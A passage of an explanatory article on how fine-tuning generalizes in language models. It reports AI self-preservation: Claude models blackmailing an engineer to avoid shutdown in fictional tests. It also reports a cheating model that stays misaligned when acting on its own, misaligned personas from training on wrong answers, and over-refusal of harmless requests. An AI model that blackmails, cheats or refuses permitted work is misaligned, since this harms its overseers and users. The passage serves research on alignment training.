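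The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona in a substantial share of answers. The models were evidently responding partly to the instruction's words rather than its meaning. Results varied a lot between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation was much harder to undo.

The tests above used examples prepared for the model, but Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions that it had generated itself under the inoculation instruction. When the test included that instruction, 11.6% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Instructions with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. A model that already gives such answers when told to has less to learn from them, which fits the idea that surprise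 drives the wider change. The same approach helped one other model but not a third.

### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Developers also need good behaviour to spread beyond the examples, which can be surprisingly hard. Anthropic tests its Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach a goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 did something wrong in 22% of such tests on average.

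In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. In the next version, they added instructions to the prompt that made the AI discuss its values and explain its choice, then removed the instructions before training.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
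|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The AI made the right choice in every example in the first set, but this hardly carried over to very similar test cases. An AI that ignores a chance to blackmail someone might do so because blackmail is wrong or just because it is busy with another task. If its answer says that it refrained because blackmail is wrong, that explanation becomes much more likely.

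In the last row, a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so these examples resemble the test much less. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The resulting model also did better in a broader check for misbehaviour than the models trained on such dilemmas.

Training on the advice examples did little to reduce misbehaviour until Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this last step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training. The choice of advice as a subject therefore doesn't explain the improvement by itself. Rewriting can also change more than the reasons in an answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasons alone made the difference.

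Kutasov and colleagues also used surprise in the opposite way to inoculation. They put an instruction to be ruthless before examples of very good behaviour, and report that this reduced misbehaviour further. This fits Tan and colleagues' argument, because good behaviour is more surprising after such an instruction and so has a stronger effect on the model.

### Lessons that stay too narrow

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because nearly all of its safety training took the form of conversations, while the AI in the test was using software tools on its own. The training included no instruction to behave well only in conversations, but it rarely showed any other setting. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so the model had learned to associate good behaviour partly with the name.

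One remedy was to add tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training conversations, even though the tools were useless for the requests. Misbehaviour in the test then fell faster. After standard safety training, the cheating model from Anthropic's other study likewise behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted on its own.

Another remedy is to train the model on documents and stories instead of demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later training by trial and error.

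OpenAI had less success with a similar approach. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, models scored about the same whether the documents described well-behaved or misaligned AIs. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

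Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change what it does only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw a sign of this when their models answered questions about values differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

Evans expects that good behaviour learned from narrow training can spread to other tasks, just as bad behaviour does. But he points out that almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want a particular kind of good behaviour nearly all the time. A model can therefore become broadly misaligned in many ways, while one that becomes broadly nicer may still not do what its developers intended.

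### Refusing harmless requests

Language models can also generalize too broadly from safety training. A chatbot that has learned to refuse requests for help with violence may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process, because the wording is similar.

Some unnecessary refusals may be worth accepting, just as a wide fear can be, when the opposite mistake would be much worse. Suppose one in 200 people who ask about mixing cleaning products wants to hurt someone. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the chatbot should answer, because the expected harm from answering is about half that from refusing. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the chatbot should refuse, even though 199 of every 200 refusals will be needless. But no level of caution justifies refusing the question about the computer, which sounds dangerous only because it contains the word "kill".

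A chatbot that refuses harmless requests is reacting to a superficial likeness, as the horse that feared brooms did. But the chatbot's error is easier to correct, because developers can collect those requests and train it to answer them.
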